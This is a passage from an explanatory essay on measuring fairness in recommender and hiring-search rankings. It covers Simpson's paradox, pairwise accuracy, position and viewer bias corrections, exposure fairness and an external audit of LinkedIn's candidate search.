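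Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, illustrate the paradox with two users and two groups of relevant items, orange and blue. The orange items rank lower than the blue ones for each user, but have the better average rank overall, 4.3 against 4.7. The following lists of eight items would produce those averages:

| User | Ranks of blue items | Ranks of orange items |
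|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | 1 | 2, 3 |
| Casual user | 6, 7 | 8 |
| Average over both users | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The ranker has less information about the casual user, so it places everything that user would like near the bottom. Most of the blue items are relevant to that user, which lowers the blue group's overall average.

Prost and colleagues derived a formula that splits the overall gap into two parts. The first arises within users' lists, and the second arises because the groups are relevant to different users. In this example, the first part puts orange 1.33 places lower and the second puts it 1.67 places higher, leaving it 0.33 places ahead. The second part depends on how well the ranker separates relevant from irrelevant items for each user and on how many relevant items compete for the top places. A group can therefore get less attention simply because its items appeal to people with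 broad interests.

A platform often learns a user's opinion of only one item, so it can't compare two relevant items in the same list. Prost and colleagues suggest reweighting the data so that both groups' items have the same mix of users. In 160 simulations, the overall gap differed from the true within-user gap by 4.0 percentage points on average, while the reweighted estimate differed by 0.9. In a real recommender, reweighting reversed the direction of the gap. Relevant items from one group had less exposure overall but more among users with similar characteristics. The result depends on whether the researchers matched users on the right characteristics.

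The overall gap is still useful for other purposes. If a ranker serves casual users badly and one group's items appeal mostly to them, the people who make those items lose exposure. But moving that group's items up relative to others in the same lists would be the wrong remedy, because the problem is poor predictions for casual users.

### Showing two items in random order

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a test that uses data from an experiment. For a small share of requests to a recommender at Google, they randomly picked two items that an earlier stage of the system had judged relevant. They showed these items at ranks 2 and 3 in random order and kept the cases in which the user clicked one of them. They could then check whether the ranker would have placed the clicked item above the other.

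The random order prevents position from favouring either group, and because the test uses high ranks, users often see items the ranker would have placed far down the list. The test still assumes that the earlier stage chose the relevant items correctly, so it would not detect if that stage had wrongly left out a group.

The basic measure is pairwise accuracy, the chance that the ranker puts a clicked item above an unclicked one. Beutel and colleagues compare it between groups over all pairs, over pairs from the same group, and over pairs from different groups. They compare clicks that led to similar engagement, such as time spent on the item, so that clicks on misleading titles do not count as successes.

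Comparing pairs of items from different groups can reveal a problem that the overall figure does not show. Beutel and colleagues give an example with three items from group A and three from group B. The table shows how many of the other items the ranker placed below the clicked one.

| Ranker's order | Clicked item | All other items | Same group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | A1 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
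| A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | B1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second, the ranker put every A item above the B item the user wanted.

In the real system, Beutel and colleagues studied a sensitive subgroup that made up about 0.2% of items. They published only how much higher accuracy was for other items than for the subgroup, not the accuracies themselves. They then retrained the ranker with a penalty for predicting clicks better for one group than for the other in mixed pairs.

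| Pairs compared | Advantage of other items, original ranker | Advantage of other items, retrained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Different groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The gap within groups arose partly because the subgroup's items were very similar to one another and therefore harder to rank. It largely disappeared when the researchers left out the most similar pairs. Retraining nearly closed the gap between groups, but partly by lowering accuracy for the other items. Overall user engagement did not change in most of the live experiments, though the subgroup was too small to have affected it much.

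### Errors between items with distant scores

According to *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020), most fairness measures for rankings compare how much exposure each group gets. Pairwise accuracy instead counts errors in the order of items, including items whose scores are far apart. Matched pair calibration examines only items with nearly equal scores, so the two tests can disagree about the same ranker.

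Suppose users click on 10% of the items they see from group A and 5% of those from group B, and the ranker scores each item with its group's average. Beutel and colleagues use this kind of ranker to show that calibrated scores don't guarantee pairwise fairness. Every A item ranks above every B item. Pairwise accuracy across groups, which is how often a clicked item from one group ranks above an unclicked item from the other, is therefore 100% for A and zero for B. Matched pair calibration with a threshold of 0.01 finds no pairs to compare because the two groups' scores differ by 0.05, and the ranker passes the inequality test because the A items get better outcomes on average.

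Whether this ranker is unfair depends on what other information was available to it, which pairwise accuracy doesn't show. If nothing distinguished the items within each group, putting A first was the best available order, and the gap in accuracy comes from infra-marginality. If the ranker could have used information about which users wanted B items but didn't, those items lost clicks for no good reason, even though pairwise accuracy is the same as in the first case.

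The same question applies to the original ranker at Google. In pairs of items from different groups, it placed the subgroup's item first about as often as users clicked on that item, so it was not obviously undervaluing the subgroup. After retraining, it placed the subgroup's items first more often than users clicked on them. Beutel and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off because it ensures that people who want those items see them. Korevaar and colleagues compare the disagreement to a long-running one about yes-or-no decisions. Critics of calibration say badly unfair decisions can satisfy it, while critics of equal error rates say achieving them may require knowingly making worse decisions for one group.

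Pairwise measures have other gaps. Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023), in *Dissatisfaction Induced by Pairwise Swaps*, point out that these measures count a mistake at the bottom of a list as heavily as one at the top, as if people looked at every rank equally. They propose giving more weight to mistakes that viewers are likely to see. They also show that the usual measures ignore ties in relevance and so would not flag a ranker that always put men above equally relevant women. Matched pair calibration would not detect this either if the scores were exactly tied, since equally good candidates have the same average outcomes once position is accounted for. An auditor could detect the bias by counting how often each group is ranked first among tied candidates.

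## What a fairness gap between neighbours does and does not show

Even among near ties, the upper item usually gets more attention than the lower one. In the basic form of matched pair calibration, the item from the group under test is always the lower one, so this difference always counts against that group.

### How position bias hides undervaluation

Suppose every item in a list has a quality of 0.30 and attention follows the curve from the worked example. A woman at rank 2 has an expected outcome of 0.18 and the man above her has 0.24, so the gap, her outcome minus his, is −0.06. For a man at rank 4 and a woman at rank 5, the gap is −0.012. An auditor who ignored attention would conclude that the ranker overvalues women. If the men and women swapped places, the gaps would be the same, and the auditor would conclude that the ranker overvalues men.

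The same effect can hide real undervaluation. If the upper item has a quality of 0.30, the lower one gets better outcomes only when its quality is above the figure in the last column.

| Ranks | Gap if both items have quality 0.30 | Quality the lower item must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.060 | 0.400 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.045 | 0.400 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.015 | 0.338 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.012 | 0.333 |

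If a ranker placed women with a quality of 0.39 below men with a quality of 0.30 at the top of the list, the women would still have worse outcomes. An auditor who pooled one pair from each row would see a positive gap only if the women's quality was above 0.373. The required advantage in quality can be nearly as large on real pages. In the study of near-tied search advertisements, at the positions where rank mattered, the lower advertisement would have had to be 11% to 20% better to get as many clicks as the one above it.

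The inequality test errs in the same direction if the auditor leaves out the position correction that Roth and colleagues propose. Lower-ranked candidates then look worse than they are, so the test misses some violations, but the omission doesn't create false ones.

A fairness violation in uncorrected data is stronger evidence than a pass, because the lower-ranked group gets less attention. If women at rank 4 have an average outcome of 0.126 and the men above them 0.120, the women lead by 0.006 despite this disadvantage, and correcting for attention increases their lead to 0.022. Trust in high ranks and viewers who stop at the first good item also favour the upper place, so neither could explain the women's lead.

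This reasoning fails where attention rises from one rank to the next. The last paper in the NBER email got more views than its rank would predict, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third product in a plain list over the first. In such cases, the lower item can outperform the one above it without being of higher quality, so an uncorrected test could wrongly indicate undervaluation.

### What near ties leave out

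A gap that remains after a sound correction for position bias shows only that when the ranker scores a woman and a man in the same list almost equally, they do not do equally well on average. The metric averages over pairs, so lists with the most such pairs count the most.

Suppose 1,000 women appear in lists for sales jobs and another 1,000 in lists for engineering jobs. In the sales lists, each woman has four near ties with men, and the ranker scores women correctly. In the engineering lists, each woman has one near tie with a man, and the ranker scores women too low by 0.05. The sales lists contain 4,000 of the 5,000 near-tied pairs, so the average gap per pair is 0.01, even though the ranker scores women too low by 0.025 on average.

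A large enough error can leave no near ties between the groups. If men and women both have qualities between 0.40 and 0.50, and the ranker subtracts 0.15 from every woman's score, the women score between 0.25 and 0.35. With a threshold of 0.02, matched pair calibration then has no pairs to compare. The inequality test could still detect the error where the groups meet in the ranking, because the best woman, with a quality of 0.50, is ranked just below the worst man, with a quality of 0.40.

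Errors at different scores can also cancel out in the average gap. Yu and Saint-Jacques describe an algorithm that scores one group at its true quality, q, and the other at 1 − q, which ranks the second group in reverse order of quality. At a score of 0.8, members of the second group do 0.6 worse than their matches, and at a score of 0.2 they do 0.6 better. If the pairs are spread evenly over the scores, the average gap is zero. Checking each range of scores separately, as Yu and Saint-Jacques do, would reveal the problem.

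Separate checks would not help if the errors cancelled out at every score. Suppose half the women who score 0.40 have a quality of 0.60 and the other half 0.20, while every man who scores 0.40 has a quality of 0.40. Both groups average 0.40, but the ranker places the women with a quality of 0.60 far too low. Pairwise accuracy, which Beutel and colleagues measure, is better at detecting this because it counts errors between items with distant scores.

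Comparing people within a list cannot detect unfairness towards those who never entered it. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) explain in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* that LinkedIn's candidate search works in two stages. A search engine first selects a small set of people whose job titles, skills and work history match the query, and a second model then scores and orders them. If the first stage overlooks women who describe the same skill in different words, the ranking of candidates with nearly equal scores in the second stage can still look perfectly fair.

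Some people enter the list but rank too low for anyone to see them. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that if a group has rarely used the platform, the model may give people in that group scores close to zero. A highly qualified member then never gets the chance to prove the score wrong.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues propose reserving a share of sessions, such as 5%, to show people who might be qualified but about whom the company has too little data. When these people did well, their outcomes would enter the training data and raise later scores. In a hypothetical example, a list that is 75% men and 25% women gradually becomes 54% men and 46% women. But if the list settled at 70% men and 30% women, the company would not know whether that split matched the mix of qualified candidates or whether the model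 had failed to learn from the new data.

### The cost in data

Near ties are scarce, and detecting a small difference requires many of them. At a click rate of about 13%, an auditor needs roughly 17,000 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point at the usual 5% significance level. If the outcome is a hire, with a rate of 1.5%, detecting a difference of one tenth of that rate takes about 103,000 pairs.

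A list of five women and six men in random order has 30 mixed pairs, but only five or six of them are adjacent. If one adjacent pair in ten has close enough scores, the auditor gets roughly one usable pair from every two lists, and 17,000 pairs require about 32,000 lists. A large platform may have that many in a day, but an outside auditor or a small job board may never collect them.

Widening the score threshold provides more pairs, but Korevaar and colleagues warn that it can hide bias among the closest ones. If score gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.02, the lower item scores 0.01 less than the upper one on average. An unbiased ranker would then produce a gap of −0.01, as large as the difference the auditor hoped to detect. Halving the threshold halves this gap but also halves the number of pairs, which increases the standard error by about 41%.

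### When attention depends on the group

The corrections for position so far use one attention curve for everyone. Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020) state this assumption formally in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*. They define position bias at rank j as the chance that an item which would succeed at rank 1 would also succeed at rank j, and assume this chance is the same for every item and every query. They note that this assumption is common in the literature.

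The gap between neighbours would misstate the difference in quality if, for example, hurried recruiters skim past women more often than men further down the list. Suppose everyone has a quality of 0.30 and attention at rank 3 is 0.45 for both groups, but attention at rank 4 is 0.40 for men and 0.34 for women. The gap, measured as the woman's result minus the man's, is −0.033 when the woman is below and +0.015 when she is above. The average over both orders is −0.009, so randomising the order does not remove the error, and women appear 7% worse than men.

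A platform can detect this by estimating a separate curve for each group from items that change rank. In the example, men lose 11% of their clicks when they move from rank 3 to rank 4, and women lose 24%. But the method works only because the groups differ in how steeply attention falls. If viewers gave women 20% less attention at every rank, both curves would have the same shape, and the shortfall would look like lower quality.

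### When viewers favour one group

Viewers may also notice everyone equally but judge them differently. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) represents this with a factor, β, for each group:

chance of a click at rank k = A(k) × β × relevance

Relevance is how well the item really suits the search. β is 1 for the group that viewers favour and below 1 for the other group. Item quality, as an analyst measures it from clicks, is β times relevance, so it includes the viewers' prejudice.

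Moving items between ranks cannot reveal β. If men and women both have a relevance of 0.30 and β is 0.8 for women, a woman's measured quality is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. Moving from rank 3 to rank 4 lowers her click rate from 0.108 to 0.096 and a man's from 0.135 to 0.120. Both rates fall by 11%, as they would without prejudice. The analyst can change an item's rank but, as Vardasbi and colleagues point out, not its group.

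This can reverse the result of a fairness test. A ranker that used everyone's true relevance would score these men and women equally. The women would then get fewer clicks than men with the same score, and the test would indicate that the ranker had overvalued the women. A ranker trained on clicks would score the women at 0.24, place them beside men whose true relevance was 0.24, and pass the test.

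Vardasbi and colleagues estimate β by assuming that true relevance has the same distribution in both groups. They divide one group's measured qualities by different values of β and keep the value that makes the two distributions most alike. Doing this separately for each search would leave too few items per estimate and would force the groups to be equal in every search. They therefore pool searches in which β is likely to be similar, so one group can still be stronger in some searches and weaker in others.

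The tests used real relevance scores from six datasets, including university entrance exams, film ratings and web search, with simulated prejudice added. With a true β of 0.8, the estimates ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, and with a true β of 0.6, from 0.55 to 0.65. The lowest estimates came from the exam scores and were about 9% too low in both cases. The method would produce roughly this error if the affected group's true scores were about 9% lower than the other group's, because it counts any real difference between the groups as prejudice.

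The result therefore depends on an assumption that cannot be checked from clicks. A measured quality of 0.24 against 0.30 could mean that the candidates are equal and viewers are prejudiced, or that viewers are fair and the candidates really differ. Vardasbi and colleagues argue that equal distributions are the reasonable default unless there is an explicit reason to expect a difference. They apply the idea only where there is a shared standard of suitability, as in hiring or college admissions, and not to a search for a roommate, where the choice is meant to reflect personal preference.

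Changing what viewers know would give better evidence. LinkedIn has a feature that hides candidates' names and photographs from recruiters. If a platform turned on such a feature for a random half of its recruiters, and women did better relative to men in that half than in the other half, prejudice would be a likely explanation for the gap.

### Whose bias is it?

As in the InstaJobs audit, LinkedIn's researchers count only wrong predictions as the algorithm's bias and attribute the rest to the people who use it.

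The main argument for this distinction is that each kind of bias needs a different remedy. For biases in people, Yu and Saint-Jacques suggest changes to the product. Telling applicants where they rank in the pool, for example in the top 10%, could encourage women who wrongly think a job is beyond them. Drawing recruiters' attention to experience and education instead of names and photos could reduce the effect of prejudice.

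Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue that engineers who build a model rarely know enough about its social setting to choose between treating people equally and producing equal results. LinkedIn therefore gives its engineers the default goal of predicting accurately for every group. It handles unequal results by changing the product, for example to notify recruiters that women are underrepresented in their search.

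The main objection is that an accurate algorithm can pass on the prejudice it predicts. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concede that their definition may only maintain the status quo and could harm underrepresented groups. They say they chose it deliberately and that it at least keeps the algorithm from adding to existing bias.

That defence is weaker if the algorithm learns from all recruiters together. Suppose men and women are equally suitable, half the recruiters treat them alike, and the other half respond to women only 60% as often. The average β is 0.8, so a model trained on all the outcomes scores women 20% too low for the unprejudiced recruiters. In those recruiters' lists, women with a score of 0.24 have a quality of 0.30, a gap of +0.06, while the gap in the other recruiters' lists is −0.06. A pooled test therefore shows no bias, even though some recruiters' prejudice lowers women's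 scores in everyone's lists. By LinkedIn's definition, this is algorithmic bias among the fair recruiters, but an auditor would have to analyse them separately to detect it.

The distinction is also hard to maintain over time, because women who rank lower get fewer chances to build the record that would raise their scores. Yu and Saint-Jacques acknowledge that their metric describes an algorithm at one moment and leaves out the effects of retraining it on the results of its earlier recommendations. They also take the algorithm's goal as given, so their test cannot show whether recruiter attention was the right thing to predict.

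### Attention as a good to be shared

Outcome tests treat unequal attention as a distortion to remove before comparing items. Other research, including 2018 papers by Singh and Joachims and by Biega and colleagues, treats attention as the thing to distribute fairly. In *Fair ranking* (2022), Patro, Porcaro and colleagues explain that this distribution matters because a platform's total exposure is limited, high ranks receive most of it, and people's income or careers can depend on their share.

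Under one definition of fairness, each group's exposure should be proportional to its relevance. Singh and Joachims apply this over many rankings. Biega and colleagues apply it to individuals, reshuffling the list so that, over time, the attention each person receives matches their relevance. In the worked example, the two groups' items were equally good, but group A, at ranks 1 and 2, had an exposure of 1.40, and group B, at ranks 4 and 5, had 0.76. Swapping the groups in half of the lists would give each an average exposure of 1.08.

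A near-tie test would not require this. Suppose everyone has the same quality and the same score, and a tie-breaking rule always puts group A first. The scores contain no error, and both groups have the same outcomes once the auditor corrects for attention.

Maximising outcomes and making exposure proportional to quality can require different rankings even when one item is only slightly better. Suppose two items have qualities of 0.31 and 0.30, and the attention probabilities at ranks 1 and 2 are 0.80 and 0.60. A ranker that maximises outcomes always puts the better item first, which gives it 33% more exposure for 3% more quality. Putting the better item first in about 56% of lists would make exposure proportional to quality and reduce expected outcomes by only 0.2%. The drop would be larger if the items differed more in quality or if the ranker often had to put much weaker items first.

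Equal exposure does not guarantee equal benefit. Patro and colleagues note that employers may discriminate among candidates who receive the same exposure, and that exposure may come too late, for example after a vacancy has closed. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues warn that making women's profiles more visible may expose them to more harassment.

Viewers' prejudice can reduce a group's clicks twice if a platform measures relevance from clicks. If men and women are equally relevant and β is 0.8 for women, equal exposure gives women 80% as many clicks as men. If the platform makes exposure proportional to measured relevance, women get 80% as much exposure and 80% as many clicks per unit of exposure, so they get 64% as many clicks as men.

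### How the assumed curve changes the verdict

Whether exposure looks fair depends on the attention curve. In a list ordered woman, man, man, man, woman, women are 40% of the candidates. With the curve from the worked example, they get 44% of the attention, so the list seems to favour them. If viewers instead look equally at the first four places and 40% as much at the fifth, women get 32%, and the list seems to favour men.

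In *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) found such reversals in real lists. Nearly all the search results for "medicare reform" came from Democratic-leaning sources, but the top result came from a strongly conservative one. The page therefore leaned conservative if most attention went to the first result and liberal if users read further. The results for "obamacare continue" leaned the opposite way in each case.

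Because outsiders rarely know the true attention curve, Sapiezynski and colleagues ask whether any curve would make a group's share of attention match its share of the list. They use curves in which attention falls by a constant proportion at each rank. They analysed 412 lists of at least 100 candidates from a résumé search engine. Under a strict standard that allows a deviation of only one standard error, about 92% of the lists could count as fair under some curve. Women were at a disadvantage under every curve in 5% or 6% of the lists (the paper gives both figures), and men in 3%. When the allowed deviation was two standard errors, every list could count as fair.

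That test is generous, because recruiters' attention may not follow the curve that makes a list fair. When the researchers used fixed curves instead, assuming that recruiters saw between 10% and 50% of the list on average, more lists underrepresented women than underrepresented men at every value they tried.

One study collected 672 lists of 100 profiles from a dating site by repeating searches with one account. A white person ranked first in 54% of the lists, although white people made up 48% of the profiles. Black people appeared more often than expected at most of the other high ranks. When attention was assumed to fall steeply with rank, more lists were unfair to Black users than to others, but with some flatter attention curves the reverse was true. The result also depended on the choice of baseline. Black people made up 13% of the distinct profiles that appeared during the week but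 16% of the average list, because the site showed some profiles more often than others.

An outcome test that averages over both orders depends less on the curve, but it needs outcomes, which outsiders can seldom get.

### An audit with ranks but no outcomes

Behzad and colleagues audited LinkedIn's candidate search without the company's knowledge, using a $170-a-month subscription. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates for 78 queries. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and their labels agreed with manual checks in 95% of 5,700 cases. Their race labels were much less reliable, with 72% agreement even after they reduced the categories to white and other.

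LinkedIn could be tested against a method it described in 2019, which keeps each group's share near the top of the list close to its share of all the candidates the search returns. If women are 20% of those candidates, the first ten places should include two women. LinkedIn reported that, in the first 100 places, the worst-represented group had typically risen from about 77% of its expected share to about 99%.

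Women were underrepresented in the first 25 places for almost every query where Behzad and colleagues could see nearly the whole list. At 25, 50, 75 and 100 places, the shortfall was significantly larger than the one LinkedIn had reported. Part of any shortfall near the top is unavoidable, since three places cannot be 20% female, but women were still underrepresented after the researchers allowed for this.

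The imbalance had mostly disappeared by about rank 100. Behzad and colleagues take this as a sign that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its rankings for gender, though less effectively at the top. But in any ranking, a group's share of the first k places must approach its share of the whole list as k grows. Some of the lists had little more than 100 candidates, so part of the improvement would have occurred without any adjustment for gender.

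The researchers also repeated searches over five days. Women in the top 25 or top 50 were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out on a later day. A recruiter who returned to a search would therefore be less likely to find the same women again than the same men. The data do not show whether the women left because someone had hired them or because the algorithm had reordered the list.

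The audit provides good evidence that, for these queries, women were less visible at the top than LinkedIn's published rule would allow. It does not show that the algorithm undervalued them. LinkedIn's score combines how qualified a candidate seems with how likely they are to respond to a recruiter, and the researchers had no outcome data to check either prediction. Their subscription also limited the search results to people within three connections of their own account, and LinkedIn may have changed its rule since 2019.

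How much the imbalance matters depends on how far recruiters read. If they stop after the first page of 25, women lose a substantial share of the attention. If they look at about a hundred candidates, as Jobindex's recruiters do, most of the women appear on screen, though perhaps after the recruiter has already chosen someone.

If LinkedIn still applies its representation rule, an auditor would need the candidates' original scores as well as their outcomes to settle the question. The rule orders candidates by score within each gender but does not compare women's scores with men's. If it requires a woman in fifth place, she may have a lower score than the man in sixth. An auditor who compared only their outcomes might conclude that the algorithm undervalues men, when LinkedIn had deliberately chosen representation over the highest expected outcome.

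Behzad and colleagues ask LinkedIn to give independent auditors access to its search, documentation of its ranking methods, better demographic data and test accounts that real recruiters cannot see. These would make an audit of exposure much more reliable. To test whether the algorithm undervalues women, auditors would also need to know whom recruiters contacted and who replied.
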